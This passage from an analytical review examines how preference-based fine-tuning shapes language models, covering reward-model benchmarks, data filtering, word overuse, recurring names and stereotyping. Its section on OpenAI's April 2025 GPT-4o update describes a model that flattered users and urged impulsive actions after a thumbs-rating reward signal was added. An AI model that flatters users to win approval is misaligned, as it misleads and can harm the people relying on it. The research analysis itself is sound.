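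With an 8-billion-parameter judge, RightDiff scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% before reinforcement learning and 71.8% after reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. Correct verdicts without matching evidence made up 5.1%, 11.5% and 21.6% respectively. Chen and colleagues claim to surpass all open-source reward models, but their comparison omits stronger ones, such as the 14-billion-parameter judge from Wang and colleagues, which scored 86.7% on the same benchmark. The reference evidence for RightDiff came from a larger language model, in cases where its verdict agreed with the existing label, so the "right" differences are the ones that model identified as material.

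The researchers tested the effect on a policy by using DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from different sources. Higher scores are better, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| General AI judge | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists (RLCF) | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Rubrics (RubricRM) | 52.9 | 41.3 |
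| Conventional reward model (Skywork) | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| RightDiff, 8B | 56.4 | 42.5 |

Checklists and rubrics did better than a general AI judge, but neither beat the conventional reward model. RightDiff's lead over that model is only about one point on each benchmark and could be due to chance, so its advantage in recognising relevant differences is much clearer for the judge than for the policy.

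### Large differences in quality and small changes in wording

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, seem to contradict the case for subtle pairs. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's human comparisons and used it to measure the gap between the two answers' scores in every pair. They then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps, and used those models to train policies. They also applied the method to DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the one human raters had chosen. For random subsets and largest-gap subsets, it shows the best result across several dataset sizes.

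| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

Despite the paper's title, the improvement is mainly in the policies. The reward models trained on filtered data ordered about as many test pairs correctly as those trained on all the data. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they assigned to the human choice, did rise, but this can happen simply because a model becomes more confident.

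The best results came from keeping 40% to 60% of the pairs. Stricter filtering generally lowered performance, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward model then learns "a relatively simplified preference". The method is weak on fine distinctions because it discards pairs that the reward model needs to learn them. If the model barely separates the two sentences about Schrödinger's cat, that pair would be among the first discarded. RightDiff's developers did the opposite for reinforcement learning and kept pairs that their judge got right in only two to six of eight attempts.

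These results are compatible because similarity in wording, difference in quality and reliability of the label are separate properties of a pair.

| Pair | Change in wording | Difference in quality | Reliability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superposition" or "entanglement" | One word | Large | High if an expert checks |
| Cat "sealed" or "shut" in the box | One word | None | No better than chance |
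| Answers from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models | Extensive | Large on average | Fairly high |
| Answers from the 72B and 32B Qwen models | Extensive | Small on average | Probably lower |

A good minimal revision changes few words but produces a large and reliable difference in quality. Filtering by score gap removes many pairs in which raters guessed or disagreed. When GPT-4 judged a sample of the Anthropic pairs 12 times each, it agreed more often with itself and with the original labels on pairs with larger gaps. Discarding pairs with small gaps can therefore help when many of the human labels are doubtful. But if an expert or a program has verified the label, a small gap may only mean that the reward model has not yet learned the distinction.

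Pairs with a very large quality gap between answers can also be uninformative. If the rejected answer is obviously useless, the policy soon separates it from the preferred one, and the gradient almost vanishes. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) trace many such pairs to unclear instructions. They had GPT-4o clarify instructions that produced poor answers, then sampled new answers from the model and built new pairs. With Llama-3-8B and DPO, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 11.9% with the original instructions to 18.8% with the clarified ones. Filtering the original data instead lowered it to 9.0%. With Mistral-7B, clarifying raised the win rate less, from 13.0% to 14.6%. Human reviewers judged that 88.4% of the rewritten instructions kept the original intent, so changes of task in the rest may explain some of the gain.

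### Differences that nobody has noticed

Preference training can learn from regularities across thousands of pairs without any rater having to notice them in any one pair. In the main experiment by Geng and colleagues, no person or judge compared the answers before training, and the labels came only from the size of the model that wrote each answer. GPT-4o's judgments later matched 80.5% of these labels, and the policy improved on questions with known answers. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave about the same average score (62.9, compared with 63.4).

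The policy can learn unwanted regularities in the same way. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answers did harm because DPO and similar methods exploit any difference that lowers the loss, whether or not it matters. The policy could therefore pick up a consistent pattern from the model that writes the preferred answers, even if every answer looks acceptable to a reader.

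Neither experiment tests for transfer of a hidden trait (sometimes called subliminal transfer), because a careful reader could probably see many of the differences in the text. A direct test would give one model an unusual preference, have it write the preferred answers for a dataset on unrelated subjects, and remove every visible reference to the preference. A control model without the unusual preference would write the preferred answers for a second dataset, and a separate policy would be trained on each. If only the first policy acquired the unusual preference, and readers could not tell the two sets of answers apart, the result would show that preference training can transfer a signal people cannot notice.

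## Observation of deployed systems

Preference-based fine-tuning is only one step in shaping a released chatbot. Developers also choose the web text, example answers and automatically checked tasks used to train it, and the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. A habit such as overusing a word can come from any of these, so the habit alone isn't evidence about preference data. In Olmo 3, for example, supervised tuning narrowed the range of answers more than DPO did. Observers can learn more about preference training when they know what changed between two versions of a model, or can test the raters or the reward model separately.

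### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much reliance on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

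The update changed several things, including how the model used memory and recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights of two reward signals may be enough to make a model favor flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank reply leads by 0.14. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a reference model that gives both replies equal probability, the optimal policy gives the flattering reply about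 seven times as often as the frank one.

Before the release, automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was likely to miss the same problems as the new training signal. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before release. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable results and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

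OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, introduce an optional early trial for some releases and announce even subtle updates.

In this case, a few careful testers vaguely noticed a problem that aggregate preferences did not reveal. The training captured the fact that users often like agreement, but the user ratings did not distinguish deserved support from flattery.

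The case isolates the effect of feedback fairly well, because OpenAI knew what it had changed and could compare the update with the previous version. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no test of the new signal alone. The signal is also closely related to preference-based fine-tuning as defined here but doesn't fully fit the definition, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer instead of comparing two.

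### Overused words

Chatbots overuse words such as "delve", and researchers have tried to separate the effect of human feedback from other causes. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They found 21 words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts. ChatGPT used these words far more often than they appeared in older abstracts, news and Wikipedia, so it was probably not just copying their frequency in its training text. A small collection of texts from different varieties of English didn't support some commentators' suggestion that raters in countries such as Nigeria favoured words common in their own English.

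The researchers also measured how predictable the abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2, with higher scores meaning less predictable. The base version scored 1.62 on human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's. The chat version scored 1.05 and 0.89, so further training had made ChatGPT's style more predictable to it. That training included both supervised tuning and RLHF, so the scores don't show which of them mattered. An accompanying study of raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence.

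*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continued nearly 10,000 abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. The paper reports this as an increase of over 8,000%, but the base rate reflects roughly one occurrence. For "underscore", the rates were 124.9 and 4.3. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and 813 of these more often than the human authors had.

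The second half of the follow-up tested raters directly. Participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts written by the tuned model. The abstracts in each pair were matched for content and length, but one contained many of the overused words and the other few. To imitate the workforce that AI companies often hire, the researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa. They excluded almost half for failing attention checks, answering too fast or leaving the task unfinished. The remaining participants made 4,039 judgments and chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

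If that preference is real, it would be a good example of a subtle distinction that training can amplify. A 52.4% share corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, if both abstracts were equally likely before fine-tuning, the optimal policy would choose the wordier style 72% of the time.

The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests, though. Its main test treats the judgments as independent, although each person made as many as 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported p-value is for a test of the 52.4% against zero instead of 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the difference from 50% is compatible with chance (p ≈ 0.13).

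In one contrary result, people chose the abstract with more of the words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", even though this word showed the largest percentage increase of all. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stood out. By 2025, raters may have learned to associate it with chatbots, which the people who rated answers for earlier models could not have done.

The rating experiment isolates human preference for certain words better than any comparison of finished models, but the researchers did not train a model on the ratings. The Llama versions they compared differ in instruction tuning and safety work as well as preference training. The researchers argue that none of the other steps is known to cause overuse of these words, which gives reason to suspect preference training but does not measure its effect.

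### Recurring names in stories

Character names are easier to count than style. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, as if the model used about 14 names equally often. Elara and Elias appeared frequently.

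When the usual names were forbidden, models repeated new ones instead, many of them invented. It worked better to have the model write the story with placeholders and then propose names by verbalized sampling, which reduced repetition by 89%. Also keeping a running count of names already used, and avoiding them, brought the reduction to 95%. The models could therefore produce many other names but seldom did so when asked for a story. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes such repetition to preference training, but they couldn't test this themselves because they compared finished models.

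The best evidence about the origin of the habit comes from a model with public training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) examined the 78,958 stories used to train OLMo 3 after its initial training on general text. Only about 3,053 of them contained any of 11 unusual words typical of the model's own stories, such as the name Elias, but these few disproportionately influenced the model's writing.

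Elias is uncommon in literature, on the web and even in the stories used for tuning, so a general preference for the most common text doesn't easily explain the model's use of the name, although it might still be typical of a certain kind of lighthouse story. The model could have learned the name from supervised examples, without any comparison of answers. But the count of tuning stories also includes preferred answers from preference pairs, so it doesn't rule out preference training. Retraining the model without the stories that use the name, removing them first from the supervised data and then from the preference data, would separate the two explanations.

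### Sameness across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied sameness on a much larger scale. They collected 26,070 real requests to chatbots that had many acceptable answers, such as a request for a motto or a metaphor. They ran 100 of these on more than 70 models, with 50 answers per model, and report 25 models in detail. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some identical phrases.

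Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. They measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Answers are therefore still more alike than the shared request explains, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

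The original paper's best-known example described metaphors for time as falling into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the correction makes the answers look even more uniform. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team has a usable sample of human answers, so nobody knows whether the models' answers are more uniform than people's.

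These observations do not isolate the effect of preference training. Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities.

### Reward models where people disagree

Another part of *Artificial Hivemind* tests reward models directly, and the critique doesn't address it. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. They calculated how well the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers matched the average human preference. The table shows the correlations for all pairs, for the 65% that people rated most alike in quality, and for the 65% with the most disagreement.

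| Reward model | All pairs | Most alike in quality | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

When GPT-4o was asked to judge overall quality, its correlation fell less on the pairs closest in quality, from 0.24 to 0.20.

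The researchers conclude that reward models handle fine differences between good answers badly. But the correlation would drop somewhat even with a perfect reward model. With 25 raters, the vote on an evenly split pair has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so much of the variation in the human averages among close pairs is noise. Checking how well half of the raters predict the other half would show how high the correlation could go.

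The low correlations on all pairs are harder to dismiss. Scores based on how predictable each answer was to 56 language models had correlations between 0.31 and 0.46, higher than those of most of the reward models. These results cover reward models alone, so they don't show how a policy trained on one would behave.

### Votes and popularity

Public rankings such as Chatbot Arena ask users to choose between answers from two unnamed models, then convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Style control is an adjustment that adds differences in length and formatting to the formula:

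$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+c\cdot\Delta\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' adjusted scores, $\Delta$ lists the differences in style, and $c$ gives the estimated effect of each difference on the vote. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, a lead of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.25 of that. The adjusted lead is 0.16, so the model would win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. If its answers are longer because they are more thorough, the adjustment removes some credit the model deserves. The result describes what voters reward, not how a model came to write long answers.

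Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and used votes to sort the answers to each question into four levels of popularity. They asked models from four families to write answers aimed at each level. When aiming for higher popularity, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Popular human answers stood out more for emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with popularity. A rule fitted to the models' answers picked the right level for human answers 24% to 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

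The paper uses "AI preference" to mean the changes a model makes when a prompt asks for more engagement. The comparison involves no reward model or preference data, so of all these cases it provides the least evidence about preference training. Votes are also an uncertain standard, since OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o began when it gave more weight to what users liked. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the models' answers to remove excess explanation, people preferred the rewritten answers to matched real ones in 67.4% of comparisons, but more often judged the real ones to be written by a human.

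## Evidence on stereotyping

A chatbot that makes every nurse a woman repeats a stereotype, because it treats members of a group as sharing a supposedly typical trait. Calling every lighthouse keeper Elias is also repetitive, but it does little harm. Critics expect preference-based fine-tuning to produce more stereotyped portrayals because it favours typical answers. Whether they are right depends partly on what "typical" means.

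### Two meanings of "typical"

A group's typical trait may simply be the one most of its members have. Suppose a base model makes 85% of the nurses in its stories women, and raters' taste for familiar text sharpens its output with an exponent $\gamma$ of 2. The share of women then rises to 97%:

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.97$$

This illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that the stories differ only in the nurse's gender and that raters have no other reason to prefer either version. At $\gamma = 1.3$, roughly what the HelpSteer estimate implies for 200-token answers at $\beta = 0.01$, the share would be about 90%.

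A slight preference about gender itself can matter just as much. If 52.5% of raters prefer the version with a male nurse, the score gap is 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, and without any typicality bias, the share of nurses who are women falls from 85% to 68%. An equally slight preference for a female nurse instead raises it to 94%.

People also call a trait typical when it sets a group apart, even if few members have it. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, model how such beliefs arise. They measure how representative a type $t$ is of a group $G$ by comparing its frequency there with its frequency in a comparison group $-G$:

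$$R(t,G,-G)=\frac{\Pr(t\mid G)}{\Pr(t\mid -G)}$$

In Bordalo and colleagues' model, types with a high ratio come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. One example is the belief that Florida's residents are elderly. The first three columns of figures below use the census data they cite. The last two are illustrations, one squaring Florida's shares, as sharpening with $\gamma = 2$ would, and the other multiplying each share by the cube of its ratio.

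| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Sharpened | Weighted by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 22% | 15% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 38% | 23% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 28% | 25% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 12% | 36% |

Sharpening reduces the share of elderly Floridians, while weighting by distinctiveness doubles it. A preference for common traits therefore doesn't by itself predict stereotypes built on distinctive ones. In the model of Bordalo and colleagues, a stereotype also depends on the comparison group, whereas sharpening involves no such group.

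The two meanings can still coincide in a language model because it learns from text, not population statistics. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, and sharpening with $\gamma = 2$ would reduce that share to about 1%. But writers may mention red hair because it is distinctive. If 60% of the Irish characters in a base model's stories had red hair, the same sharpening would raise the share to 69%. Preference training could then amplify a distinctive stereotype because the pretraining text had made it the most common portrayal.

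### Typical pictures with one error

The clearest test of whether scoring models favour typical content over correct content uses images. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) introduces PROTOBIAS, a benchmark of 45,400 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture fits the prompt but shows a less typical subject, and the other shows a more typical subject but gets one detail wrong. For a prompt describing an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it, the correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat with branches that don't match the prompt.

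Language models wrote the descriptions, and three image generators turned them into pictures. Two other models checked each picture against its own description, without comparing the two pictures in a pair. The correct and incorrect pictures scored almost the same on average for visual quality (76.34 and 76.21), so the typical pictures didn't simply look better.

The benchmark has 18,397 pairs showing animals, 12,984 showing objects and 14,019 showing people. The pairs showing people combine religion, nationality or sexual orientation with attributes such as wealth, intellect and morality. One prompt asks for an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. For people, "typical" means that a group and an attribute are often associated in data, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a stereotype. Roy and colleagues don't regard any identity as inherently more typical.

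The table shows how often each scorer failed to rank the correct picture first, on 900 pairs that people also judged. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are reward models trained on human feedback, while CLIPScore uses no preference data and measures how well a picture matches a text.

| Scorer | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 68% | 69% | 66% |
| HPSv2 | 75% | 62% | 62% |
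| ImageReward | 48% | 38% | 52% |
| CLIPScore | 75% | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 44% | 46% | 49% |
| Human majority | 9% | 18% | 14% |

A failure rate near 50% could mean that a scorer can't count branches and is choosing almost at random, but a rate of 75% requires a consistent preference for the wrong picture. PickScore and HPSv2 failed well over 50% of the time in all three categories, so they seem to favor typical pictures strongly enough to outweigh the error. ImageReward shows no such preference overall, although it was also trained on human feedback.

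When asked which picture better matched the prompt, people usually chose the correct but less typical one, which makes it harder to blame raters for the reward models' errors. CLIPScore failed about as often as the worst reward models, which suggests that a bias toward typical pictures can arise before any preference training. However, the six people in this study were researchers and graduate students who were asked specifically about the match to the prompt. Raters who compare pictures quickly or by general appeal may well overlook a detail such as a branch.

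As a remedy, Roy and colleagues trained a scorer, ProtoScore, on 12,000 pairs from the benchmark. It chose the correct picture in 95% of the test pairs for animals, 98% for objects and 91% for people. But the correct picture in every training pair was the less typical one, so the scorer could have learned to give unusual subjects higher scores. Testing it on pairs in which the typical picture is correct would show whether it had.

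The researchers describe ProtoScore as an initial step, partly because its agreement with people, corrected for chance, is only about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure understates how often they agree. When both nearly always choose the correct picture, high agreement is expected by chance, and the correction discounts most of it. For objects, the published figures imply that ProtoScore and the human majority made the same choice in about 84% of pairs, assuming every majority favoured one of the two pictures. GPT-5 matched the majority in about 65% of pairs, yet its corrected agreement is higher.

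### From a reward model to portrayals of people

A biased scorer matters most if training with it changes a generator's output. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied this in video models in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. Their prompts describe a person doing one of 42 things, such as baking cookies, without giving a gender. The researchers generated ten videos per prompt and had three vision-language models classify the person's apparent gender and ethnicity. They compared two pairs of existing models, each consisting of a model before and after tuning with reward models. The percentages below are calculated from their bias scores.

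| Video model | Tuned on preferences? | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | No | 74% | 91% |
| InstructVideo | Yes | 76% | 93% |
| VideoCrafter-2 | No | 88% | 83% |
| T2V-Turbo-V1 | Yes | 92% | 78% |

Men became more common in the outputs of both tuned models when prompts named an ethnicity. When prompts didn't name one, the share of White people rose in one model and fell in the other. An index of ethnic diversity nevertheless fell in both. Most of the imbalance existed before preference tuning.

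Comparing finished models does not show whether the reward model caused these changes, so Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the same video model with different image reward models. Portrayals shifted towards whichever gender the reward model favoured, while ethnic representation remained uneven. They also changed the mix of people in a preference dataset and report that reward models trained on it could steer videos towards more balanced portrayals. These experiments are causal evidence that a reward model's preferences about people can change a generator's output.

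The evidence that raters supplied the original bias is weaker. In one of the two image datasets that Cai and colleagues examined, raters tended to prefer pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities. In the other, they tended to prefer pictures of women for 11 of 18. Coin tosses would produce splits at least this uneven about 8% and 48% of the time, respectively. White people were the group preferred most often, at 43% and 40%, but this shows a preference only if they were less common among the rejected pictures.

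Preference tuning also made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more stable from one video frame to the next. Developers want this stability, since a character shouldn't change identity halfway through a video, but it makes stereotyped portrayals more consistent too.

### Training on a group's most common answer

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on preferences that represent whole groups of people. They sorted respondents to Pew Research Center surveys of US opinion into 13 groups by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. A language model rewrote each survey question as a conversational message and wrote replies arguing for the different answers. In every preference pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different answer.

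Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method completely discards disagreement within a group. If 45% of a group choose answer A, 40% choose B and 15% choose C, the method marks A as better in every pair that includes it, just as it would if the group were unanimous. Ordinary preference averaging at least records how many raters chose each side.

They also excluded questions on which all the groups had the same most common answer. For gender, this left 450 of the 1,065 training questions, mainly ones on which men's and women's most common answers differed. The preferred replies are therefore "typical" in both senses, because each is the most common one within its group and the selection of questions emphasises what sets the group apart.

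The researchers trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on these pairs, separately for each group. The table shows results on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed.

| Training | Chooses own group's most common answer | Chooses the other group's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised tuning on preferred replies | 37.7% | 30.3% |
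| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Models trained with DPO distinguished the groups better than models trained to imitate the preferred replies. The test questions didn't name a group, so the differences must come from the training data. The training data for Democrats and Republicans had the same questions but different preferred answers, and the resulting models took different sides. This is causal evidence that preference labels can make a model express the majority view of a particular group.

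Models trained on Democrats' answers started closer to their target and improved more than those trained on Republicans' answers, so the gap between them roughly doubled. Models trained on women's answers improved about three times as much as those trained on men's. Zhao and colleagues caution that unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, because some groups may have more consistent opinions, or opinions further from the base model's.

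The training also affected answers on other subjects. The researchers tested the models on posts by people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict. Models trained on Democrats' answers tended to affirm the writers more than before, while those trained on Republicans' answers tended to affirm them less. The posts gave little or no clue to the writer's politics. These changes may reflect moral attitudes carried over from the surveys rather than a general tendency to flatter.

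The researchers scored only each model's most likely answer, so the study can't show whether less common opinions disappeared from the range of answers. Two models can both favour answer A even if one gives it 46% of the time and the other always does. The researchers also trained each version only once, so the effect of random variation in training is unclear.

### Individuals reduced to their group

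Some studies find that chatbots replace individuals with group averages, but not all of them test preference training. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) used only prompting, without training any models or including base models for comparison. Their results show how finished chatbots respond to demographic information, but preference training is only one possible cause of those responses.

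Seven models predicted how 1,000 respondents answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values. The models made their predictions first without any information about the person and then with a profile listing details such as age, education and occupation. Profiles improved the correlation between predicted and actual answers for five models. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 0.584 to 0.613.

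The researchers then tested whether a model's predictions for a person were closer to the middle of that person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. A randomly chosen member of the same group was closer about half the time. GPT-5.1's predictions were closer for 80.8% of people and Qwen2.5-72B's for 83.2%, but Llama-3.1-8B's were closer for only 28.0%. When the researchers shuffled people between groups, the rate fell clearly for five of the models, which means that the predictions depended on the demographic details.

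A high rate isn't necessarily an error. Someone who knows only a stranger's age, education and occupation, and must give one guess per question, would do well to guess the middle answer of similar people. That strategy would score 100% on this measure. Harm arises when an application treats the guess as the user's own opinion or ignores better information about the user.

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with conversations about careers or investments, in which GPT-5 simulated the users. The average rate fell from 66.2% to 43.8%, which they interpret as a partial reversal of stereotyping. But moving a prediction away from the group's average doesn't always bring it closer to the person's real answers. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, but the correlation between its predictions and people's real answers also fell, from 0.613 to 0.539 with career conversations and 0.574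 with investment ones. In a smaller test with 80 real conversations, predictions from three of four models also moved away from the group averages.

Models flatten differences more selectively when they simulate musical tastes. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the profiles of 9,249 people from a US arts survey and asked which of 17 kinds of music each person liked. In the survey, women were about 11 percentage points more likely than men to like Broadway music, after adjusting for other characteristics. The models exaggerated this difference by a further 45 points. Women were also 5 points more likely to like country music, which doesn't fit the stereotype, and the models nearly erased that difference.

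Sharpening the real majority's answers can't explain all of this. Only 19% of the survey's respondents liked folk music, so sharpening would make that answer rarer, but 82% of GPT-4.1's simulated respondents liked it. The models were also slightly worse at simulating wealthier and better-educated people, so the errors weren't confined to groups one might expect to be rare in training text. Like Zhong and colleagues, Ma and colleagues prompted finished models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced these caricatures.

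### Open and hidden stereotypes

Preference training can also reduce stereotyping. If only one of two answers contains an insulting generalisation, most raters can see the difference and reject that answer. At a low $\beta$, a 2-point gap in reward score is enough to make the insulting answer practically disappear, provided that the reward model also gives lower scores to new answers containing such insults.

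Stereotypes that appear only across many outputs are harder to penalise. Neither a story with a nurse called Anna nor one with a nurse called Tom is objectionable. A gender imbalance becomes visible only when someone counts the male and female nurses in many stories, and a rater comparing two answers never sees that count. Developers could correct the imbalance by rewarding a balanced set of answers, but a reward model that scores each answer separately can't measure balance across them.

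Early evidence of this divide came from a study of dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models judged speakers of African American English and standard American English. Human feedback had reduced openly stated prejudice against Black people, but it hadn't removed prejudice triggered by the dialect alone. The models are now several generations old, so the result shouldn't be taken as a description of current models. It still shows why asking a model directly for its views on a group is a poor test for stereotypes.

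*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) later tested reward models themselves, using stereotyped statements instead of dialect. It converted existing bias datasets into preference pairs. Leading reward models favoured continuations that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but they favoured stereotyped continuations about gender and profession. The two tendencies nearly cancelled in the overall bias score. A model that leans 20 points towards stereotypes on half the pairs and 20 points against them on the rest would average zero, even though it isn't neutral on any of them.

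This pattern may arise because preference training corrects the stereotypes that developers and raters watch for most closely. It could also come from differences between the datasets or in what the models had learned before preference training. In either case, a policy trained with such a reward model could become fairer about religion while becoming more stereotyped about nurses, and a single bias score would not show either change.

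### What researchers have shown causally

The argument that typicality bias causes stereotyping depends first on raters preferring familiar text because it is familiar. The HelpSteer estimate shows only a correlation, and familiar text may also be clearer. The argument also depends on reward models learning this preference from raters. PROTOBIAS shows that some image reward models favour typical pictures, but it doesn't show where that preference comes from.

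Experiments provide causal evidence for the later steps. When Cai and colleagues changed the reward model, the portrayal of gender in videos changed. Zhao and colleagues changed which opinions the training pairs preferred, and chat models took different sides as a result. Both teams deliberately introduced a preference about people or their opinions, so their experiments don't show that an ordinary preference for familiar wording would have the same effect.

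No published experiment appears to have tested every step from raters' preference for familiar text to more stereotyped model outputs. Researchers could start with a language model whose stories contain both male and female nurses and collect human comparisons of those stories. They would then train one policy on the original choices and another on the same pairs with the influence of typicality statistically removed. If only the first policy made nurses more uniformly female, raters' preference for familiar text would be a likely cause. The statistical adjustment would have to preserve differences in writing quality, because removing everything that correlates with typicality would also remove part of what makes a story clear. The experiment should also separately count distinctive traits, such as red hair in Irish characters, because these may become more common even if the portrayal of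 nurses stays the same.
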